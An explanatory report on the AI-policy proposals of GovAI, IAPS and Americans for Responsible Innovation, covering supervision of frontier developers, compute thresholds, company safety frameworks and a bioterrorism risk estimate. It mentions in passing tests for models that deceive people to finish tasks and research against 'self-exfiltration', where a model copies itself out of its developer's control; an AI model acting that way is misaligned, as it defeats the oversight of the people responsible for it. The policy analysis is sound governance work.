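# What GovAI, IAPS and Americans for Responsible Innovation ask of AI policy, and what their proposals assume

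## The three organisations and the idea of an incremental ask

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) are nonprofit organisations that work on public policy for advanced artificial intelligence. All three treat severe harm from AI as a real possibility, but they mostly ask for moderate measures: supervision of frontier developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level), tests of what the models can do, disclosure, and export controls on specialised AI chips. None leads with a demand that AI development stop. Whether these measures would be enough depends on facts about AI that the groups seldom spell out, such as how fast it will improve and how well anyone can measure it.

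### The organisations

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI at Yale University in 2016. According to its website, the group moved to the University of Oxford in 2018 and left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit under its present director, Ben Garfinkel. But the charity Effective Ventures was its legal sponsor for a time, and GovAI counts 2025 as its first full year on its own. In US law it is a 501(c)(3), a charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts but can do only limited lobbying. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended that year with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million, almost twice as much as in 2024. Its funders included Coefficient Giving (a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

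GovAI publishes research, advises and trains people. In 2025 it hosted 81 fellows on three-month programmes, its researchers commented on AI companies' draft safety policies, and Markus Anderljung, then its director of policy and research, helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. GovAI has close ties to industry. Dafoe now holds a senior post at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Team* page, and former fellows work at OpenAI and Anthropic. In an earlier statement on conflicts of interest, GovAI ruled out donations from for-profit organisations and said it would ask staff with conflicts to withdraw from decisions.

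IAPS is a think tank within a larger one, Rethink Priorities, a 501(c)(3) based in California. IAPS explains that Rethink Priorities, as its fiscal sponsor, handles its operations and holds it accountable through Rethink Priorities' own board. IAPS takes money only from philanthropic organisations and individual donors. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a $2.9 million grant for salaries and other running costs. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) reported ten new staff and 29 policy fellows chosen from over 5,600 applicants.

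IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* names policymakers and industry leaders as its audience, and most of its subjects involve national security, from chip smuggling to US-China relations. IAPS presents itself as a research body, but its staff also brief people in Congress and the executive branch. IAPS says its research shaped two bills in 2025: the Chip Security Act, which drew on its work on location verification (ways of checking where a chip is), and the Stop Stealing Our Chips bill, which adopted its idea of a whistleblower programme for export violations.

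ARI is the advocate among the three. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) introduced it to the public the following March as a group for "policy advocacy in the public interest". It is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for social-welfare organisations that lets them lobby without the limits placed on charities. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances, lists revenue of $501,673 and no employees for 2023. *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, an entry in the online reference Longterm Wiki, puts its lobbying spending at $2.1 million but gives no year, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale. The same entry credits ARI with helping to organise a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, opposed a federal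 ban on state AI laws. Carson also speaks to Congress directly, as in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026), which he gave to the Senate Commerce Committee on the liability of online platforms and the lessons for AI.

According to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, the group refuses money from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States, and donors have no part in running it. Its supporters include Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving, which has also funded GovAI and IAPS. Because a shared funder may have picked the three groups for similar outlooks, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though this does not make their arguments worse.

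### Institutional positions and named authors

The three organisations differ in how far a publication commits them to its views. GovAI's research posts carry a notice that they represent their authors' views rather than the organisation's. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills), which is among the best-known arguments to come out of GovAI, carries this notice. In its annual report, GovAI likewise writes that "a GovAI researcher" had described supervision as a potentially good approach. Much of the work is also written jointly with people at other organisations. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) has 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other think tanks, and only a few at GovAI.

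*National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, comes close to stating an institutional position. It replies to a White House request for comments and calls for specific regulation of frontier models. Its title describes it as a response "by the Centre for the Governance of AI", though it also names its four authors. Such papers are rare, so "GovAI's view" can usually mean only the view of the researchers who signed a given paper.

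IAPS speaks in its own name much more readily. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, names the institute as the submitter in its opening and uses "we" for its recommendations throughout. Individual researchers sign many of the underlying studies, but IAPS often adopts the results on its website, with phrases such as "we recommend" and "IAPS proposes". ARI's positions are the most clearly institutional, since it publishes principles, priorities and draft rules as its own and its president defends them in public.

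All of this concerns published work, but GovAI also prepares tailored analysis for governments and companies, and IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* mentions "both public and nonpublic work". Private advice may be bolder or more cautious than published work.

### Compute, evaluations and the agencies

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Developers get it from specialised chips, which they own or rent in large data centres. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, cited an analysis in which the compute behind noteworthy AI systems had grown 4.2-fold each year. Policymakers are interested in compute because chips are physical goods that officials can count, license and stop at a border, which is hard to do with ideas or software.

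A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. It equals the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the number of seconds the training lasts. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would give about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Some regulations use a training compute threshold to decide which models they cover. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can work out the total before training begins, when there is no model yet to test.

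An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers may check whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives people to finish a task. The science is still young, and in its 2025 submission IAPS listed better evaluation methods among its priorities for government research. It also named automated AI research, cybersecurity, weapons and manipulation as areas that needed specialised tests.

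A safety framework is a developer's own document about dangerous capabilities. It sets thresholds beyond which a system would pose an unacceptable risk, and policies for staying below them. GovAI calls doing this well "a considerable challenge" that will probably need much scientific study.

Two agencies in the US Commerce Department come up repeatedly in the proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. The first recommendation in ARI's *Our Priorities* is to strengthen CAISI and "codify" it, which means establishing it in law so that a later administration could not simply close it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, including those on advanced chips, and both ARI and IAPS want it to have more help with enforcement.

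### Incremental asks and pauses

An incremental ask is a policy request that adds rules, information or government capacity while AI development continues. ARI's listed priorities are almost all requests of this kind: protection for employees who report dangers, reports on large data centres, evaluation of advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A pause, by contrast, halts some class of AI development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The boundary between incremental asks and a pause is less clear than these definitions suggest, and whether a pause is a good idea is a separate debate.

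The main difference between the two is that an incremental rule lets developers carry on unless something goes wrong, whereas a pause makes them wait until someone is satisfied that they may carry on. But an incremental rule can include a stop. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) is a blueprint for federal standards, outside checks and disclosure. If those fail to prevent serious threats to the public, ARI would let the government go to court to block or halt a system's development, internal use or use by outsiders. A safety framework is similar on paper, since a developer that crosses its own threshold without adequate safeguards is supposed to hold back.

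The effect of such a stop depends on its trigger. If the threshold is low and the evidence is easy to gather, developers may be stopped for much of the time, and the rule becomes in effect a pause. If nobody can measure the trigger, the stop will never take effect, and the rule is incremental regardless of its text.

### Three premises

A premise, in the sense that matters here, is something that must be true of the world for a policy to do its job. Three premises can plausibly be ascribed to groups that ask for incremental measures:

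1. AI will take years, not months, to become extremely powerful.
2. Capabilities grow gradually, and testers can measure them.
3. Ordinary effort will be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend.

These are hypotheses inferred from what the proposals ask for, not taken from a named critic or from a creed the groups have adopted. A new office takes years to staff, so asking for one seems to assume that those years will be available. Proposing a rule with a capability threshold seems to presuppose that someone will notice when a model reaches it. Proposing a programme that lets development continue seems to assume that safety research will keep up.

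IAPS gives this way of reading some support. According to its caption, a diagram in IAPS's work on strategic visions for AI governance shows views on key disputed questions feeding into a strategic vision, and the vision into policy priorities. But inferring an organisation's priorities from its views is much safer than inferring its views from its priorities, because people with quite different views of the future can arrive at the same request.

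The groups' writings fit the first premise poorly. The first of ARI's *Ten Principles for AI Policy* says that nobody can confidently predict which path AI will take, from "technological stagnation to hypergrowth", and that policymakers should suspend judgement and look for policies that work across that range. In 2025 IAPS told the White House that experts disagree about the timeline but that major breakthroughs were likely within the current administration. ARI's priorities do describe capabilities increasing "over the coming years", which slightly favours the slower picture, but this is a stock phrase and so only weak evidence of what ARI expects.

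The second premise combines two claims, that capabilities rise gradually and that tests detect the rise promptly. Either could be true without the other, since capabilities could jump and be detected the same day, or rise slowly without the tests detecting it. IAPS has considered the possibility that the first claim is false. In a memo called *Scaling Securely*, it asked how the United States could prepare for "rapid and unpredictable jumps" that might exceed safety guardrails, and in its review of 2025 it called for institutions ready for capabilities that advance faster than people's understanding of them. GovAI's researchers have encountered the problem too. They helped to ask experts when language models would reach certain capabilities relevant to biological risk, and GovAI reports that models had already crossed thresholds that the experts did not expect until after 2030.

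There is less evidence of the organisations' views on alignment. ARI lists misalignment among the emerging dangers and wants public money for research into safety and into how models work internally. IAPS's requests included work on preventing "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. These requests don't imply that alignment is easy, but they also don't show that either organisation expects to need more than a well-funded research programme, so the third premise remains open at this stage.

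### When a proposal depends on a premise

Such quotations show what people have considered, but a proposal may still depend on a premise its supporters doubt. Under a more useful test, a proposal depends on a premise if it fails to achieve its purpose when the premise is false.

Suppose a town inspects a fairground ride once a year, and the owner rebuilds the ride every week. However good the inspector is, the certificate is out of date by the second week, so the inspection protects riders only if the ride stays much the same between inspections. The rule depends on that premise even if nobody at the town hall has thought about it, and even if the official who wrote the rule knows how often the owner rebuilds the ride.

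The town could fix the rule without guessing how often the ride will be rebuilt. It could require the owner to report each change within days, or allow the inspector to close the ride at short notice. Either provision would be a hedge, meaning one that keeps a policy useful when one of its premises turns out to be false. ARI's blueprint has a similar hedge, which gives developers four business days to disclose material changes in how far they have automated their own research.

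The result of the test also depends on what the job is. If the town wants the yearly visit mainly to train inspectors and keep a register of owners, weekly rebuilding matters much less. Some incremental asks have this purpose. ARI argues for building "regulatory muscle" (people, institutions, processes and laws) and for starting with harms that AI already causes, because the future risks are uncertain. Such a request can still be useful if the forecast is wrong, provided there is time to build that capacity.

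*Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, similarly recommends that policymakers recognise when a policy is based on an assumption without firm evidence, and work through the assumption's consequences and the arguments against it. This is easier when advocates identify their assumptions themselves. *Radical Optionality* begins its case for building government capacity with a list of assumptions, including a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and profound uncertainty about what such systems could do. Someone who accepts both can want more government capacity without believing that progress will be slow.

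### Other reasons to ask for less than a pause

What an organisation asks for depends on political feasibility as well as its forecasts. Someone who expects extremely powerful AI within eighteen months may still ask for a reporting rule, because a legislature might pass it. Even supervision can look like a lot to ask. The LessWrong post *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that it may seem strange to discuss "the most ambitious version of frontier AI regulation" in the present political climate. Audience also affects wording. When IAPS addressed the Trump administration in 2025, it endorsed the president's view of AI as an opportunity and presented its safety proposals as ways to build trust in American AI, wording that an advocate with any timeline might have used.

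The groups' other reason for keeping their asks incremental is the harm that delaying AI could do, which they state openly. IAPS wrote of AI's growing abilities that "we want this growth to continue", for the sake of scientific discovery and better lives. In GovAI's annual report, Garfinkel asks how decision-makers can ensure that valuable systems are "developed quickly and adopted widely" before he asks how they can protect the public. ARI warns against rules so heavy that the United States would fall behind China and Russia. It also fears that if AI advances without adequate guardrails, a crisis could destroy public confidence and lead to overregulation. By that argument, moderate rules now are partly a way to avoid much harsher ones later. The argument holds on both short and long timelines, provided the rules arrive before the crisis.

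## GovAI's case for supervising frontier developers

GovAI's researchers have argued since 2023 that governments should regulate frontier developers, but their preferred method has changed. In 2023 they wanted enforceable safety standards and, perhaps later, licences. By 2025 one of them, Peter Wills, was arguing for supervision, in which public officials follow a few companies closely and judge for themselves when to step in.

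### From standards and licences to supervision

In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier models needed rules of their own. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and capabilities spread fast through theft, imitation and open release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted experts, academics and consumer representatives to help write safety standards, and developers to report enough about their work for regulators to understand it. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough, so they wanted governments to enforce the standards.

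They weighed two ways of enforcing the standards. A supervisory authority could fine companies that broke them, name the offenders publicly and, in egregious cases, shut them out of the market. These penalties would come only after a breach, whereas a licensing system would require developers to get the government's permission before releasing a frontier model widely, and possibly before training one. They compared a development licence to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before test flights in the United States. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and warned that it could overburden developers of the models that existed in 2023.

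Schuett and colleagues told the White House much the same that year. They said developers should have to assess risks, give outside experts access and report large training runs, and might later need a licence. They summed up their approach to computing power as "more compute, more responsibility".

Both texts are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI itself was advocating licences in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the federal government has since opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and the state bills that became law require much less.

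Wills set out his alternative in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Supervision gives officials a lot of power with limited oversight, so he allows it only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

In the 2023 scheme, experts would write the standards and the authority would enforce them. Wills largely reverses this order. Officials would first learn how the companies work, and rigid rules would come later if the evidence supports them. This makes sense if nobody yet knows how to write a good standard. Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded that the evaluation methods needed to apply one did not exist. Other GovAI researchers also proposed a flexible regulator, guided by broad principles, in a study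 of British policy, according to GovAI's annual report.

### What a supervisor sees, judges and orders

In the scheme Wills describes, a legislature first bans companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they submit to supervision. Without the ban, a company could decline to cooperate.

The supervisors then gather information, starting with regular reports on what the developer is doing, its safety measures and its test results. If something in a report worries them, they can ask for internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. They can also look into unannounced models that the company uses internally. The LessWrong post *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which builds on Wills's paper, adds more technical sources: the reasoning that models write out before answering, anonymised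 logs of their outputs, and versions of the models that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It suggests that supervisors should generally see whatever the company's own safety team relies on.

Supervisors judging this material look first at how the company manages risk and only then at the risk itself. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises large banks this way. Its examiners check that a bank has sound procedures for finding and controlling its risks, and they look at the underlying data when a question is important or an answer looks misleading. They may ask a banker, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" An AI supervisor might similarly start with the developer's procedures and try to reproduce a safety test only if the result was surprising.

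Wills expects supervisors to begin by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another and offering informal guidance. If they find serious risks, they could require changes to a system, delay its release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also stagger releases so that institutions critical to safety have time to adapt to a new capability.

Suppose the law requires developers to test whether each model could help with biological weapons before public release, and a company trains a very capable model but uses it only for its own research for six months. The company would not have to test the model during that time, or apply for a licence if one were required only for public release. A supervisor, however, would read about the model in a regular report and ask who had access to it, and could insist on tighter controls that week.

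Supervision and licensing are less distinct on paper than in practice, because a ban that lifts when a company submits to supervision is already a sort of licence. In practice, an applicant for a licence must show in advance that it meets the standards, whereas a supervised company can carry on until an official finds a reason to intervene. That makes supervision an incremental proposal, though it includes the power to stop a company.

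### The comparison with banks and nuclear plants

Wills takes his model from bank supervision, and the LessWrong post gives figures for its scale. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, which sent it daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, where the regulator keeps resident inspectors. The post counts only three to six American companies at the AI frontier. Supervising them with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would take between 45 and 120 people, a small agency by federal standards, and the companies could fund it through fees, as banks often do.

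The comparison is imperfect because bank and nuclear supervisors have agreed measures of danger, such as value at risk (the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed) and core damage frequency (how often an accident would be expected to damage a reactor's core). AI has no equivalent. The LessWrong post argues that this gap makes flexible supervision more attractive than fixed rules. That is true of writing the rules, but an official who wants to delay a release worth billions of dollars will have to defend the decision to a minister or a judge, which is harder without an accepted measure of danger.

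*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, makes the broader objection that existing forms of oversight were developed for slower activities within one country, where people could describe the risks beforehand and mostly undo the harm afterwards. It argues that bank supervision fails at national borders. A government can also rescue a failed bank at great expense, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once copies are circulating.

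Wills lists several drawbacks. Supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily or too zealously, companies may not know how to comply, and the confidential information supervisors hold would attract hackers. Officials may also become too deferential to the companies they oversee, a problem that supervision tends to make worse, according to the LessWrong post. Some officials will hope for a well-paid job in the industry, and others will come to share the company's views after years of daily contact. AI companies pay far more than governments, so this deference is probably the most serious of the problems. Wills recommends careful institutional design and good hiring, which is sensible but depends a lot on the quality of the officials.

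### Deciding who is covered

Supervisors need a way to decide which companies to supervise, and Wills suggests compute as a natural starting point. Heim and Koessler (2024) made the detailed case for this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, while at GovAI. The figure for a model's training compute is available before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small companies. At the prices they assumed, the final training run cost about $7 million for a model at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about $70 million at 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP pose "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

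But compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute generally reduces a model's prediction errors, which tends to make it more capable and so riskier, but each of these links is imperfect. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold only as an initial filter. A model above it would trigger reporting, testing and perhaps some precautions that the developer could drop if they proved unnecessary. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needed.

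#### How many models would a threshold catch?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed such thresholds by the end of 2028. They worked from a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, using 296 entries from 2017 to 2023, and built the forecast in stages:

1. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, in which the lower one counts three times as much. They call the weighting subjective.
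2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
3. They drew the largest model's share of the year's training compute at random from between 5% and 50%.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns, in which models ten times larger receive roughly ten times as much compute in total. About 90% therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
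5. They filled each size class with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out, counted the models above each threshold, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

The results below are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the third counts only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
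| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 to 2023, their intervals contained every historical count. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had also used those years to fit the model, so the test was easier than predicting the future. The database leaves out less notable models, which biases the median estimates downwards. But some of the models counted will never be on sale in Europe or the United States, so a regulator there may have fewer to oversee.

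A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, which the authors say could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. A threshold that moves with the largest model keeps the number at around 15 a year. But it would release models from oversight just because someone else had built a bigger one, which is a poor reason if the danger comes from what a model can do rather than from its size relative to other models.

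The growth is less of a problem for supervision than for rules that apply model by model, because a supervisor is assigned to a company, which may release several of the models in the table. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models.

#### Efficiency

One common objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would need about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in five years, well under even the European threshold.

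Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency weakens the connection between compute and risk, but say regulators can lower the threshold over time and add other measures, such as tests of capability or the number of users. They also see reasons to raise the threshold, since cheaper computing brings smaller companies above it and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. Regulators could therefore face pressure to move it either way, and lowering it to keep up with efficiency would add to the numbers in the table.

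In their reply, they also say they "do not anticipate an abrupt disruption" in the relationship between compute and risk, and expect any shift to happen gradually over an extended period. This is one of the clearest statements in GovAI's work that assumes gradual change, although it concerns the usefulness of compute as a measure and not the speed of AI progress as a whole. If the relationship broke down within months, a regulator that revises its threshold every year or two would miss the models it needed to catch.

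#### Inference compute

The other objection concerns inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Many newer models improve their answers by reasoning for longer, which uses more compute each time someone runs them but doesn't add to their training compute. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), published by GovAI, cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might then use 10,000 times more inference compute to match one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly reports that reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary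 models with ten times the training compute.

Ord would still keep thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable models will probably remain above the threshold. The gains from inference also tend to level off. He suggests that regulators test models with a generous inference budget, which the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take into account. Another option is a second, lower threshold for models specially trained to reason at length, though he admits this would complicate the rules.

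Ord's report also shows how quickly advice in this area can become outdated. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. By 2025, according to reports that Ord cites, xAI had used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as on pre-training for Grok 4, so counting only pre-training would have missed about half of the total.

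Ord is more worried about inference during training. A developer could let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat. The company's best model could improve a great deal before anyone outside heard of it, and the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the European market. Ord concludes that companies should have to disclose their current capabilities and their plans for improving them, and sees this problem as an argument for regulating companies instead of models. Supervision would help, since a supervisor already inside a large developer can find out about an unreleased model however much compute was used to train it. The threshold's weakness would then matter mainly for companies that never reached it.

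### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

Without supervisors, most detailed safety rules are in the companies' own safety frameworks. CSIS finds that state laws and international schemes increasingly agree on requiring developers to write and publish such a framework. GovAI's researchers have looked at two weaknesses in these documents: outsiders may not know whether a company follows its framework, and the company can change it.

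To address the first problem, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a company follows its safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 had already committed to such reviews, which are a form of assurance, meaning checks by someone other than the developer. Determining whether the framework's measures would contain the risk requires a different kind of check, called an adequacy review.

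There is reason to doubt that frontier developers' safety frameworks are adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it was unclear who had the final say, and that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company can easily comply with such wording without taking those steps.

Some frameworks also let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that the justification relies on marginal risk, the amount that one model adds to the risk already present. Suppose three companies all block requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and one stops. The second can argue that removing its own block adds little risk because anyone who wants such help can already get it, and the third can then argue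 the same. Each may be right about its own contribution, but the public ends up with three unprotected models instead of one. The brief warns that standards could collapse suddenly in this way or erode through small, unnoticed steps, and calls for more scrutiny before anyone treats the practice as a good one.

#### Anthropic's rewritten policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of this kind, with version 3.0. The original set safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic had said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, and that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold that required demanding safeguards.

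In their March 2026 GovAI analysis of the change, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second also allowed this when a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, similarly says in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, though it was easy to get the impression that they were binding.

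Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved the protection of model weights against theft by states into the recommendations. It kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports explain why it decided to go ahead with its models, including some it uses only internally.

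Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a promise the company would probably break, and they value the extra disclosure. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework". They add that if the problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

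The new version also redefined a threshold for AI that does AI research. Previously, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one, and Anthropic no longer commits to making that case. A compliance reviewer could therefore approve conduct in March that would have violated the policy in January.

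This is a problem for any law that requires companies to publish and follow a framework, because each company writes its own legal duties. Anthropic has a separate document for its statutory obligations, so rewriting the RSP does not automatically change what the law requires of it, but Anthropic wrote that document as well. Freezing the frameworks would be a mistake, since early versions contain errors and, as Williams and Freund argue, the documents need to change as capabilities grow. It would be better to let someone outside the company object to revisions, and a supervisor with the powers Wills describes could do so. A supervisor could also impose the same safeguard on every developer in the country at once, which would remove much of the competitive reason for weakening it, though foreign developers would still be out of reach.

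### Time, expertise and the power to delay

Wills proposes that the government build expertise and an early warning system now, hold off on rigid rules, and have oversight that can be "quickly scaled up later" if serious risks emerge. This assumes that a warning will come early enough to act on and that an agency can expand quickly. Wills recommends supervision partly because the field moves too fast for fixed rules, but his plan works much better if officials have a few years to learn before they face a hard decision.

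Officials would start with little information and expertise. In his note to GovAI's 2025 annual report, the director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that decision-makers "often lack essential information even about AI systems' current capabilities". They do not know, for example, whether AI is already making any form of terrorism meaningfully easier. He adds that expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, are "uncomfortably scarce". The lack of information is a good argument for giving officials access to what companies know, but the shortage of experts means that the new agency would have to recruit from a very small pool. Its staff would also have to keep up with changes in companies' policies. Anthropic's list of past policies and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) show five versions taking effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

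Supervision would still have some use if AI progress were fast. Access to internal models would give the government earlier notice than a rule that applies at release, and ordering a delay takes less expertise than deciding which safeguard a model needs. But these powers protect against fast progress only if the agency has them from the first day. An agency that received reports for two years before it could act on them would not have that protection.

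Alignment is a harder problem for the proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies mostly described open research questions instead. A supervisor can make a careless company adopt a safeguard that its competitors already use, but cannot order one that nobody has invented. If ordinary research soon produces the missing safeguards, a delay might last weeks. Otherwise, the supervisor will have to let the company go ahead despite a risk that nobody knows how to control, or keep extending the delay until it amounts to a pause.

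## GovAI's attempt to turn capability tests into risk estimates

Officials supervising AI developers would lack the agreed measures of danger that bank and nuclear supervisors use. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI tried to supply such a measure for bioterrorism by estimating how many more people would die each year if an AI system passed certain tests of its usefulness to a bioterrorist. Rules that take effect at a capability threshold assume that someone can estimate such harm before it occurs.

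He had little earlier work to build on. A year before, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had described the existing studies as nascent, and often speculative or limited in their methods.

### From a test result to a number of deaths

Righetti considers only cases where one person or a very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. States, larger groups and other weapons would need separate estimates, so his figures cover only part of the biological risk.

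His main scenario starts with two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, access to AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points. And a panel of national security judges rates attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. To get from there to deaths, Righetti multiplies six inputs:

1. The number of people with the education and money to try. He took US data on degrees and wealth and scaled them up to the world.
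2. The share who could succeed in a laboratory. He used published estimates and a survey of experts and forecasters, whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude.
3. The share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. He compared terrorist plots, assassination attempts and large robberies.
4. The chance that such a person would try in a given year. He relied mostly on the few known cases and on rates of other rare violence, such as attempts to kill US presidents.
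5. The chance that a release would grow into an epidemic. This comes largely from private conversations with experts, and he withholds much of the detail for security reasons.
6. The deaths in such an epidemic, for which he used the history of natural pandemics.

He considers the evidence good for the first and last inputs and poor for the second, fourth and fifth. The table gives his central estimates for the first four inputs. Where a cell has two figures, the second applies once AI has passed both tests. The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it.

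| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would then succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a release per year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

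(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his derivation makes clear that these are success rates.)

The bottom row adds up to about 0.8% a year before the tests and 5.7% after. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the annual probability of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. He also ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range, and got nearly the same probabilities, 0.15% and 1.05%. His abstract rounds the second figure to 1.0%.

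In the simulations, annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Dividing the extra 12,000 deaths by the extra 0.9 percentage points of probability gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each, which is close to the $8.75 million he takes from a US government agency.

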